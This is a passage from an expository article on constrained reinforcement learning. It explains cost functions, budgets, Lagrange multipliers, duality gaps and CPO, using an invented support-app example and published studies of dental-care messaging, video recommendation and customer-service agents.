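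The paper reports results relative to an algorithm that ignored costs. Two methods that adjusted a multiplier during training removed 97–98% of the cost above the budget but kept only 24% and 33% of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, an earlier algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, kept 78% of the reward but left 59% of the excess cost. The better of the two multiplier methods kept 51% of the reward in the sparser environments and 15% in the denser ones, so a budget of 25 was evidently a much tighter limit in some environments than in others.

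### Events, states and outcomes

Two people who check the same log will agree on the total of a yes-or-no cost, but this kind of cost counts a light touch the same as a crash, so it gives the policy no incentive to choose the touch. Suppose four of the invented app's six distressed days are mild and two are severe. A prompt brings 1.25 units of engagement on a mild day and 2 on a severe one, which keeps the average at 1.5. If a prompt has a cost of 1 on both, the best policy uses the whole budget of 1.5 on severe days, where it gets more engagement per unit of cost. If a prompt on a severe day has a cost of 3, it brings only 0.67 units of engagement per unit of cost, and the best policy moves all its harmful prompts to mild days. The reward falls from 27 to 25.88. The designer then has to justify the 3, which is harder to do for psychological harm than for the speed of a collision.

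The designer also has to decide whether to attach the cost to an act, a state or an outcome. In Safety Gym, pressing the wrong button is an act, being inside a circle is a state, and a displaced vase is an outcome. The choice makes little difference for a robot, because all three happen within moments of each other, but it can matter for an app, where they can happen far apart in time.

The hypothetical app assigns a cost to prompting a user on a day when they are distressed. It fully controls whether it sends these prompts and can count them immediately. But the cost is the same whether a prompt upsets the user or helps them, so it depends on the designer's belief that such prompts are usually harmful.

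A cost on the state would be 1 for each day the user is distressed. In the example, prompts don't affect mood, so this cost comes to 6 under every policy. Every policy therefore exceeds a budget of 5 and meets a budget of 7. Suppose instead that each harmful prompt adds 0.2 distressed days in the following month. A budget of 6.3 distressed days for that month would then allow 1.5 harmful prompts if users would otherwise have had 6 distressed days, and 3 if they would have had 5.7. A cost on the state also counts distress from bereavements and bad weeks at work against the app, so the designer has to know how much of that distress to expect.

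Outcomes such as a user seeking emergency care are closest to what people want to prevent. But they are rare and may come weeks after the prompts that contributed to them, so the learning system gets little information about which prompts to avoid.

### One budget or several

When there are several harms, the designer can add them up under a single budget. If n₁ and n₂ are the expected numbers of two harmful events, and w₁ and w₂ are their costs, the pooled limit is

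$$w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 \le d.$$

Suppose an ill-timed prompt costs 1, a missed crisis costs 10, and the budget is 10 per month for a group of ten users. The budget then allows ten ill-timed prompts or one missed crisis each month. It also allows a mix, such as five ill-timed prompts a month and one missed crisis every two months.

The rewards determine whether the policy misses crises or sends ill-timed prompts. Suppose the group has 60 distressed days and two crises a month, and the app catches a crisis only if it asks a safety question that many users dislike. Omitting the question gains 20 units of engagement for each crisis missed as a result, while ten ill-timed prompts gain 15. The highest-reward policy within the budget therefore misses one crisis a month and sends no ill-timed prompts.

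As with a single harm, multiplying the costs and the budget by the same factor changes nothing. The best policy depends on the ratio between the costs. If a missed crisis costs 13 times as much as an ill-timed prompt, a budget of 10 allows 0.77 missed crises, which earn slightly more reward than the ten ill-timed prompts the same budget allows. Above a ratio of 13.3, the missed crises earn less, and the best policy switches to sending ten ill-timed prompts and missing no crisis. A designer who picked a ratio of 10 as a round number, meaning only that a missed crisis is much worse, would therefore get a policy that uses the budget on missed crises instead of ill-timed prompts.

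Separate budgets prevent this exchange. With a limit of ten ill-timed prompts and another of 0.01 missed crises, the app cannot make up for missing more crises by sending fewer ill-timed prompts. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a robot benchmark that extends Safety Gym to eight types of constraint, defines the problem with a limit for each cost. But training then has to find several multipliers at once. Pooling is reasonable when the harms are similar, or when people would accept a certain number of one in place of the other, but neither is true of ill-timed prompts and missed crises.

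A constraint does not limit harms that its cost function leaves out. In Safety Gym's first level of goal tasks, the robot can hit a vase without incurring a cost, and in the first level of pushing tasks, it can do the same with a pillar. Ray and colleagues warn that handwritten specifications may omit some unsafe behaviour or even accidentally encourage harmful behaviour.

A budget on one harm can create another. The invented app's night messages are worth 0.5 units of engagement each. Suppose users respond to only one message a day. Without a budget, the app never sends a night message, because a daytime prompt always brings more engagement. A budget of 1.5 for prompts on distressed days leaves 4.5 distressed days a month on which the app may not prompt. If nobody has put a cost on lost sleep, the best policy sends a night message on each of those days. This raises the reward from 26.25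 to 28.5, while the measured cost stays at 1.5.

### A burden term in a dental-care app

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, is a real example of the prompting problem. Its users brush with an electric toothbrush that transmits sensor data, and twice a day a learning algorithm decides whether to send them an encouraging message. Too many messages annoy people, who may then stop responding. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the reward accounts for this burden.

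They measure the quality of a brushing session, Q, as the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm learns from

$$R_t = Q_t - C_t, \qquad C_t = \begin{cases} \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B_t > b]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A_t > a_1] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A_t > a_2] & \text{if the app sends a message,} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

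The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of decision times at which the app sent a message. Both averages give more weight to recent days. The first term penalizes messaging someone who already brushes well and has received messages more than about half the time (a₁ = 0.5). The second penalizes messaging anyone who has received them more than about 80% of the time (a₂ = 0.8). The scientific team chose these thresholds. It set b, the threshold for brushing well, to 111 seconds, the median brushing time in an earlier study with sessions capped at 120 seconds. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, so a user can count as brushing well while falling short of that recommendation.

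This is a fixed penalty, and there is no budget. Its purpose also differs from that of the costs discussed so far. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, a simple learner that compares the immediate rewards of its actions and ignores their effects on later states. Trella and colleagues expected too little data per user to train anything more elaborate, so they used C as a rough estimate of how much a message would reduce future brushing by tiring the user. They judged the resulting policies only by brushing quality, so burden that irritated people without making them brush less would not count against a policy.

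Trella and colleagues chose the weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulation. They built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people, none of whom had received any messages, so they had to make up both the effect of a message on each user and the habituation. When a simulated user had received too many messages, the effect of further messages shrank to 80%, 50% or 0% of its former size for at least a week. For each of these three levels, they tried a grid of weights in simulated trials with 72 users and recorded the total brushing quality of the average user and of the user at the 25th percentile.

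Setting both weights to zero gave the worst result every time. Higher weights generally worked better when habituation was stronger. For the user at the 25th percentile, the best ξ₁ was zero, because people who brush badly rarely meet the condition for the first penalty. The team planned to set both weights to 100, as a compromise between the average user and the worse-off user, and to reconsider them when it had more data.

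The simulated users tire of messages under the same conditions and thresholds that trigger the penalty, so it is unsurprising that the penalty helped. The simulation can show which weights suit people who behave this way, but it is not evidence that real people do. The weights are also large. A message to someone who brushes well and has had messages more than 80% of the time would incur a penalty of 200, while a session can score at most 180, so no improvement in brushing could make up for it. This is close to a ban, although the algorithm fits a linear model to the reward and would only approximate the sharp threshold.

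The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each of whom took part for 70 days. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 72 patients because an engineering fault had spoiled the data from the other seven. They tested whether the algorithm had learned when messages help. For each of 16 situations, they compared the advantage it had learned to predict for sending a message with the predictions from 500 simulated trials in which messages had no advantage in that situation. A pattern that also appeared in those simulations was probably due to chance.

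They highlight three situations. The algorithm learned that a message helps in the evening when a user had been brushing badly (about 28 seconds), had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a message doesn't help in the morning when the user had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received messages 45% of the time and had opened the app. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that messages help on a morning after a week of bad brushing and fairly frequent messages, but simulations without any real effect produced much the same pattern.

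These findings are encouraging for the algorithm but provide little evidence about the burden term, because the paper doesn't compare versions with and without it and leaves the trial's main health results to a separate analysis. When the software failed to build a schedule, a backup procedure sent messages with a probability of one half, whatever the user's state. This happened three times and affected between one and five participants each time. The burden term had no influence on these messages because it was only in the reward, which the backup procedure did not use.

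A larger randomised trial may settle whether the app as a whole works. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 230 participants and a planned run from January 2026 to September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group gets the coaching, so this trial cannot isolate the effect of the burden term either.

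### Watch time and likes at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, uses the CMDP formula itself. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, maximise the total time that people spend watching, subject to lower bounds on other responses such as likes, comments and shares:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[\text{watch time}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{response } i] \ge C_i \text{ for every } i.$$

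A floor on likes is mathematically the same as a budget with a cost of −1 for each like. Most of the constrained quantities are things the platform wants more of, and none directly measures harm to the viewer.

The formula includes a floor Cᵢ for each response, but the method never uses these floors. It first trains a separate policy for each response, then trains the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the separate ones. Cai and colleagues set the multiplier that controls how close to the same value for all responses because that was more practical in production. A reader therefore cannot look up how many likes or comments the platform considered enough.

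The offline test used a public dataset of 68 million records from about 27,000 users. Users gave a negative reaction called "hate" in 0.048% of records. The table shows the main results as changes relative to a policy that imitates the recommendations in the data.

| Method (offline test) | Watch time | Likes | Comments | "Hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate for the weighted sum of all responses | +1.7% | +12.6% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
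| A separate estimate for each response | +1.1% | +11.0% | +5.8% | −8.5% |
| No response given priority | −7.4% | −4.9% | +5.2% | −57.0% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | +18.8% | +15.6% | −18.8% |

The first two rows show another reason not to pool. Every view produces a watch time, but very few produce a hate reaction. When a single model estimated the sum of all responses, the frequent signal obscured the rare one, and hate reactions rose by 28%. They fell when the responses were estimated separately. Severe harms are usually rare, so the same problem could affect any cost that adds them to frequent minor ones.

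Cai and colleagues conclude that their two-stage method performed best, and it did on watch time, likes and comments. They fault the method in the third row for losing watch time, which was the platform's main goal. The ranking would have changed if the platform had treated hate reactions as a harm and set a budget at half their existing level. The third method would then have been the only one in the paper to meet the budget, though it lost 7.4% of watch time.

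In the live test, the platform randomly assigned users to its existing system or one of the new methods. The two-stage method raised watch time by 0.379%, shares by 3.376% and downloads by 1.733%, but comments fell by 0.619%. Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in the other responses significant, so the fall in comments is not significant by their standard. They nonetheless attribute it to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting, and comments fell under all the learned policies. If the floor had been the existing level of comments, none of these policies would clearly have met it. The live results don't include hate reactions.

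The platform later launched the method fully. These measurements cannot show whether its users were better off, because someone who stays up too late watching and sharing videos improves every number except comments.

### Whose cost it is

The limited cost can fall on someone other than the user. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use a CMDP, to train a language model to handle customer-service conversations about food delivery for the Chinese company Meituan. The company bears the cost of the agent's expensive decisions, such as offering compensation, and the average cost has to stay within a budget. The reward combines the satisfaction of a simulated customer with another language model's scores for following service rules.

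The customer's interests are thus in the part of the formula with no guaranteed minimum. If many customers deserve compensation in the same month, the agent has to turn some of them down or satisfy them more cheaply, for instance with sympathetic words, to stay within budget. The penalty depends only on the decision, so a refund that the company owes is penalized as much as one that merely ends an argument. Gao and colleagues want to prevent what they call false successes, in which an agent solves the problem by spending too much. This is a sensible aim for a business, but it shows that readers can't assume a method limits harm to users because a paper calls it "constrained", and have to check what the cost measures.

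### Where a budget can come from

Before choosing a number, the designer has to choose the budget's denominator. The invented app's budget is 1.5 harmful prompts per user per month. A company might prefer a rate per prompt, because rates are easy to compare between products. If the app sends one harmful prompt every four distressed days, each user gets 24 harmless and 1.5 harmful prompts a month, so one prompt in 17 is harmful. If the company kept this rate as its limit and began prompting twice on calm days, the app could send each user three harmful prompts a month, doubling the harm without exceeding the limit.

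The most convenient way to set the budget is to measure the current system's cost and require the new policy to do no worse. At least one policy, the current one, is then certain to satisfy the budget, provided that conditions have not changed. But the current level may be bad. If the existing version of the invented app prompts on every distressed day, its measured cost is 6, and a budget of 6 restricts nothing. A company could even get a generous budget by releasing a careless version first. For a new product, the relevant comparison may be with having no app at all, where the measured level of harmful prompts is zero.

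Professional and legal standards don't depend on the company's own record. OpenAI gives the example of making a self-driving car match traffic safety standards, and suggests that governments might one day use measurements of AI safety to set standards. Some existing standards look like budgets. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive an average of no more than 20 millisieverts of radiation a year over five years, which caps their five-year total, and no more than 50 in any single year.

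Most rules don't supply a number that could serve as the budget. Traffic law, for example, forbids careless driving without allowing each driver a certain number of collisions. A designer who turns that law into an acceptable collision rate is making a new decision and can't cite the law as authority for it. The same would be true of a professional rule against pressuring people in distress. That rule directly supports only a budget of zero, so a designer who sets the budget at 1.5 has departed from it. When a standard does provide a number, it is usually meant as a minimum level of safety that careful people will exceed, whereas a policy trained for reward tends to go right up to the limit.

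The third option is to ask the people who bear the harm. In Oralytics, the scientific team set the thresholds for how many messages were too many, although it was the users who would be annoyed. Users can describe aspects of a harm that logs don't record, and their agreement would answer part of the objection that the designer is trading away other people's interests.

But it isn't obvious what to ask. Someone who says that two ill-timed prompts a month would be tolerable is setting a limit for herself, not agreeing to an average of two across all users, under which she might get ten. Her answer on a calm day may also differ from her answer on a distressed day, when the prompts arrive. And asking current users leaves out people who left the app because of its prompts.

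Averaging the answers makes matters worse when the harm is concentrated. Take the earlier example of 100 users, of whom ten got 15 harmful prompts each in a month and the rest got none. Suppose the ninety, who have never experienced such a prompt, say three a month would be fine, and the ten say they want none. The mean answer is 2.7 and the median is 3. Either would permit more harm than the budget of 1.5, under which the ten were already getting a prompt every second day. The ten users' answers would count for more if the designer asked them separately and gave them their own budget, but the company would first have to find out who is often distressed.

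## Training under the limit: how a cost reaches the policy

The designer defines the cost and sets a budget for its total over a whole period, but the policy chooses one action at a time. To keep the policy within the budget, the training algorithm has to estimate how much each action adds to that total.

### From a single cost to a change in the policy

Three functions supply that estimate:

$$V_c^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],\qquad A_c^{\pi}=Q_c^{\pi}-V_c^{\pi}.$$

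The cost value function V_c gives the expected total cost from state s onwards if the system follows policy π. Q_c gives the expected total if the system takes action a first and then follows π. The cost advantage, A_c = Q_c − V_c, is the extra expected cost of that action compared with the policy's average in that state. The equivalents for reward are V_r, Q_r and A_r. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks usually estimate V_r and V_c from recorded runs.

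If the invented support app prompts on one distressed day in four, its policy has an average cost of 0.25 on distressed days. A prompt on such a day has a cost of 1, so the cost advantage of prompting is 0.75. The reward advantage, calculated the same way, is 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125. Later days cancel out of both advantages because prompts in this example don't affect the user's mood.

The multiplier λ combines the two advantages:

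$$A_\lambda(s,a)=A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a).$$

When λ = 1, prompting on a distressed day has a combined advantage of 0.375, so training makes these prompts more frequent. When λ = 2, the combined advantage is −0.375, so training makes them less frequent. More generally, if a policy prompts on a share q of distressed days, the combined advantage is (1.5 − λ)(1 − q), which changes sign at λ = 1.5 for any q below 1.

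The usual way to change a neural network's policy is to move its parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A_\lambda(s,a)\big],$$

which raises the probability of actions with a positive combined advantage and lowers the others. As Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out, this step needs no special algorithm. For a given λ, it is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward. The system then collects new runs with the changed policy, measures their cost, adjusts λ and repeats the cycle.

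Value functions matter more when an action has later consequences. In a variant of the app, the chance of distress tomorrow is 10% after a calm day, 60% after a distressed day without a prompt and 80% after a distressed day with one. If the app never prompts distressed users, they are distressed on 6 days in 30. If it prompts on a quarter of distressed days, a user who is distressed tomorrow can expect 0.56 more harmful prompts from then on than a user who is calm. Prompting a distressed user today raises the chance of distress tomorrow by 20 percentage points, so it adds 1 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 1.11 to the expected cost. The prompt also makes calm days rarer, and the app always prompts on calm days, so the prompt's net gain in engagement falls from 1.5 to 1.22.

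### The linear program

In that variant, the total cost isn't proportional to q, because more prompting leads to more distressed days, and each distressed day is another chance to prompt. The number of harmful prompts per day is 0.2q/(1 − 0.4q). In a larger problem, the reward and cost can be nonlinear in many policy parameters at once, and a search over policies may stop at one that is only locally optimal.

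The linear program that Kushwaha and colleagues describe avoids this because its unknowns are frequencies. In the discounted case, these form the occupancy measure ρ(s,a), which records how often the system is in state s and takes action a:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, set out the resulting problem, which in the notation used here is

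$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)d,$$

$$\sum_{a}\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

Here ν(s′) is the chance of starting in state s′. The last line is a flow condition: the time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the process starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Everything in the problem is now a weighted sum of the unknowns. Standard solvers for linear programs find the global optimum, and the policy follows from it by division:

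$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

The variant of the app illustrates the flow condition. Using long-run shares of days instead of discounted ones, let x be the share of days that are distressed with a prompt, y the share that are distressed without one, and z the share that are calm. Users must become distressed as often as they recover, so 0.1z = 0.2x + 0.4y. The shares add up to 1, so z = 0.8 − 0.4x. The reward per day is z + 1.5x = 0.8 + 1.1x, which is linear in x. A budget of 1.5 harmful prompts in 30 days means x ≤ 0.05. At that limit, users have 6.6 distressed days instead of 6, the app prompts on 22.7% of them, and the reward over 30 days is 25.65. Each harmful prompt now adds 1.1 units of engagement, because it leads to 0.4 fewer calm days on which to prompt. The ratio of the two figures from the value functions, 1.22 and 1.11, is also 1.1.

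This method requires the transition probabilities and a table with one entry for every state and action. An app whose state includes what users have written has neither. Bai and colleagues remove the first requirement by sampling from a simulator. Sampling error would normally leave the final policy slightly over budget, so they train against a budget strict enough to cover the error. To get within ε of the best reward without exceeding the original budget, their method needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier result. Halving ε therefore takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 32. The "zero violation" in their title refers only to the final policy's expected cost.

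### Running the multiplier

Without a table, most methods return to the multiplier. After each round k of training, they update it by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\bigr),$$

where η is the step size. In the original app, let λ start at 0 with η = 0.1, and let the app find the best policy for the current λ in every round. As with the fixed penalties earlier, that means prompting on every distressed day when λ is below 1.5 and on none when it is above. At exactly 1.5, the app breaks the tie by holding back.

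| Round (invented app) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Harmful prompts per user | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A cost of 6 raises the multiplier by 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45, and a cost of 0 lowers it by 0.15. Round 8 is the same as round 4, so the pattern repeats every four rounds. Each cycle has one round with a cost of 6 and three with a cost of 0, an average of exactly 1.5. The average reward is (33 + 3 × 24)/4 = 26.25, the same as under the best policy, although no single round uses that policy and no fixed penalty singles it out.

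The multiplier λ is the reward the app loses for each harmful prompt, and training adjusts it to hold the app to its budget of 1.5 harmful prompts per user. While λ is below 1.5, a harmful prompt gains the app more than it loses, so the app exceeds the budget and λ rises. Once λ is above 1.5, the app stops sending harmful prompts and λ falls. The multiplier therefore hovers around what a harmful prompt is worth to the app, 1.5 units of engagement. In the variant where prompts prolong distress, it would hover around 1.1, even though the prompts do more damage. A designer therefore can't infer the severity of the harm from the multiplier.

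The multiplier also reflects past excess: unless λ hits zero, its change from its starting value, divided by η, equals the net cost so far above the budget. By round 4 of the example, that excess is 1.35/0.1 = 13.5 harmful prompts per user. The later cycle never offsets them, because λ never falls below 1.35 again. A smaller step makes this worse. With η = 0.01, the app prompts on every distressed day for 34 rounds before λ passes 1.5, and the excess reaches 153. Starting λ at 10 with η = 0.1 avoids any excess, but then distressed users get no prompts for 57 rounds. These delays matter little in a simulator, but if each round is a month with real users, they mean nearly three years of over-prompting or nearly five years of lost engagement.

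### Zero duality gap

The app's multiplier settled into a cycle with the right average. Whether a multiplier can always achieve the best reward depends on a comparison between two problems. For each λ, let

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\,\bigl[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr].$$

D(λ) is never lower than the best reward within the budget, since a policy within the budget has J_c ≤ d and so loses nothing from the second term. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ). The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best reward within the budget.

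For the app, D(λ) = 33 − 4.5λ up to λ = 1.5 and 24 + 1.5λ beyond it. Its minimum is 26.25, at λ = 1.5. This equals the best reward within the budget when random policies are allowed, so the gap is zero. If the app could only prompt on all distressed days or on none, the best reward within the budget would be 24 but the dual value would still be 26.25, leaving a gap of 2.25.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every ordinary CMDP in which rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because reward and cost are generally curved functions of the policy, as in the variant of the app, and such problems often have a gap.

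Their proof goes through occupancy measures. Let R(b) be the best reward under a budget of b. Take the best policies for two budgets and average their occupancy measures. The average is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, and that policy's reward and cost are the averages of the original two. It follows that R at the middle budget is at least the average of R at the two ends, so the graph of R never bends upwards. A straight line can then touch the graph at b = d without cutting through it, and the slope of this line is the optimal multiplier λ*:

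$$R(b)\le R(d)+\lambda^*(b-d)\quad\text{for every budget } b.$$

This inequality implies that raising the budget by one unit can increase the best reward by at most λ*.

The theorem covers all random policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match every policy to within a total difference of ε in the action probabilities in each state, the dual value falls short by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. They concede that common policy networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution, so these networks may not come close to every policy.

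Their convergence result for the multiplier also assumes that reinforcement learning gets near the true maximum for every λ. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path search found the best response to each λ. It shrank more slowly with a single policy-gradient step per round, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

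### When the right multiplier does not give the right policy

Even when the gap is zero, training with λ* as a fixed penalty can fail. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of these it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise be in R₀ as much as possible. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

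With multipliers, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If both multipliers are below 1, its best policy spends half the time in R₀, the maximum possible, and nothing makes it divide the other half evenly between R₁ and R₂. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ permanently, and likewise for R₂ with the roles reversed. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step gives the same reward, so every policy is a best response, including one that never visits R₂.

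The same research group produced both results, and they are compatible. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 the dual value is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the share of time the best policy spends in R₀, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires. But knowing that these values are equal doesn't tell a designer which policy to use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best responses to λ* always include the optimal policies, but they may include many others too. The app has the same problem at λ = 1.5. The problem is probably common, since a problem with a fixed penalty always has a non-random best response, while the best policy under a budget is often random.

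One remedy is to average the policies from many rounds. For the app, a company could assign each user at random to the policy from one round of the cycle, so that a quarter of users would get six harmful prompts in the month and the rest would get none. The company could instead average the occupancy measures, which produces the policy that prompts on each distressed day with probability one quarter. Both methods have the same expected reward and cost, but the most affected tenth of users average 6 harmful prompts under the first and 3.4 under the second. With large neural networks, a developer would have to store every round's policy or find a single network that reproduces their average, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call a difficult problem in itself.

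Their own remedy is to keep updating the multiplier λ after training. The system treats λ as part of the state, so it learns a best response for every value of λ. In use, it raises or lowers λ according to the costs it observes and changes its behaviour to match. They prove that the long-run average cost then meets the limit with probability 1 and that the reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far a single step's cost can be from its limit. In a test where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

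This method would be stricter than an ordinary budget if applied separately to each user of the app, because the guarantee covers every individual sequence of events. No user could receive 15 harmful prompts a month indefinitely while others received none. But it limits only the long-run average, so a month with six harmful prompts followed by three months without any would still comply. If each month counts as one step, the bound guarantees a reward within about 1 of the optimum at η = 0.1.

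### When nobody knows the dynamics exactly

The zero-gap theorem takes the transition probabilities as given. Nobody knows exactly how much a prompt raises the chance of distress the next day, so a cautious designer might specify a range and require the policy to stay within budget for every value in it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that the gap can then be nonzero.

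Their example has two states. The agent earns reward in the first and must collect a minimum discounted total of a second quantity, which is available only in the other. One action always keeps the agent in the first state, and the other action leaves it with an uncertain probability. The worst case for the reward is a high chance of leaving, while the worst case for the second quantity is a low one. If the chance of leaving lies between 25% and 75%, the discount factor is 0.5 and the required total is 0.1, their formulas give a best worst-case reward of 1.727 and a dual value of 1.755.

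The earlier proof fails here because it relies on finding one policy that reproduces the average of two others. Under uncertain dynamics, a policy that matches the average for one set of probabilities does not match it for another, and the two worst cases involve different sets. An agent that chose between the two policies with a single weighted coin toss at the start, then followed its choice throughout, would reach 1.755. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' remark that other researchers have proved a zero gap for a different class of policies. They also note that multiplier methods may still converge when the gap is positive.

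The gap in this example is small (0.027, or about 1.6% of the reward), and it's unclear how large such gaps are in realistic problems. Ma and colleagues respond by dropping multipliers. Their method tries to lower the worst-case cost whenever the policy is over its limit and to raise the reward otherwise. In a grid world where they trained on reliable movement and tested on slippery ground, it learned a longer, safer path, while a similar method that ignored the uncertainty took the short one.

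### PID control

Deep reinforcement learning rarely finds a best response in every round. Instead, it adjusts the policy a little, then the multiplier a little. In the app, q stops changing only when λ is 1.5, and λ stops changing only when q is a quarter. Suppose λ has just reached 1.5 while the app still prompts on half of all distressed days. q is not changing at that moment, but the cost is 3, so λ keeps rising. Then q starts to fall, and by the time λ is back at 1.5, q is well below a quarter, so the two keep circling the solution.

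PID control, a standard technique in engineering, can damp this motion. With e_k for the excess J_c(π_k) − d, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k=\max\Bigl(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Bigr).$$

The three terms are proportional to the current excess, its accumulated sum (the integral) and its latest change (the derivative). The ordinary multiplier has only the integral term. In the situation just described, the cost is 1.5 over budget, so a proportional term with K_P = 0.1 would add 0.15 to the penalty, bringing it to 1.65, which would already push q down. The derivative term adds to the penalty while the cost is rising, possibly before it passes the budget. The drawback is that there are two more constants to tune.

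Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use a related correction. When the policy is over budget, their method replaces λ by

$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where g is the excess and ∇g shows how steeply the cost responds to the policy's parameters. The second term is like the proportional term in PID control, except that its strength adapts to the slope. Where a small change of parameters has a large effect on cost, the correction is gentle, to avoid overshooting. The constant α is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove in one step. If q itself were the app's only parameter, the cost would be 6q and the slope 6. At q = 0.5, a full correction with α = 1 would take q straight to 0.25, and one with α = 0.3 would take it to 0.425.

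### Constrained Policy Optimization

The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, CPO for short, does not carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. It predicts the cost of each candidate policy and chooses among those that it expects to meet the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

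The prediction adds the cost advantages of the new policy's actions to the current policy's cost, but it uses the states that the current policy visits. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one by limiting D̄, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their action probabilities differ.

In the original app the prediction is exact, because prompts don't change how often users are distressed. Training that began with no harmful prompts would raise q to 0.25 and stop there. In the variant where prompts prolong distress, the prediction is too low. Starting from a policy without harmful prompts, the predicted cost of moving to q = 0.25 is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, but the new prompts raise the number of distressed days to 6.67, so the true cost is 1.67. Smaller steps reduce the error, and the next round can correct it.

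Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how bad the error can get:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε_c is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The guarantee is loose for long-running problems. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows an excess of 1,400 times ε_c. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the bound says nothing unless ε_c is below about 0.07. A stricter version of the update would never exceed the budget at all, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

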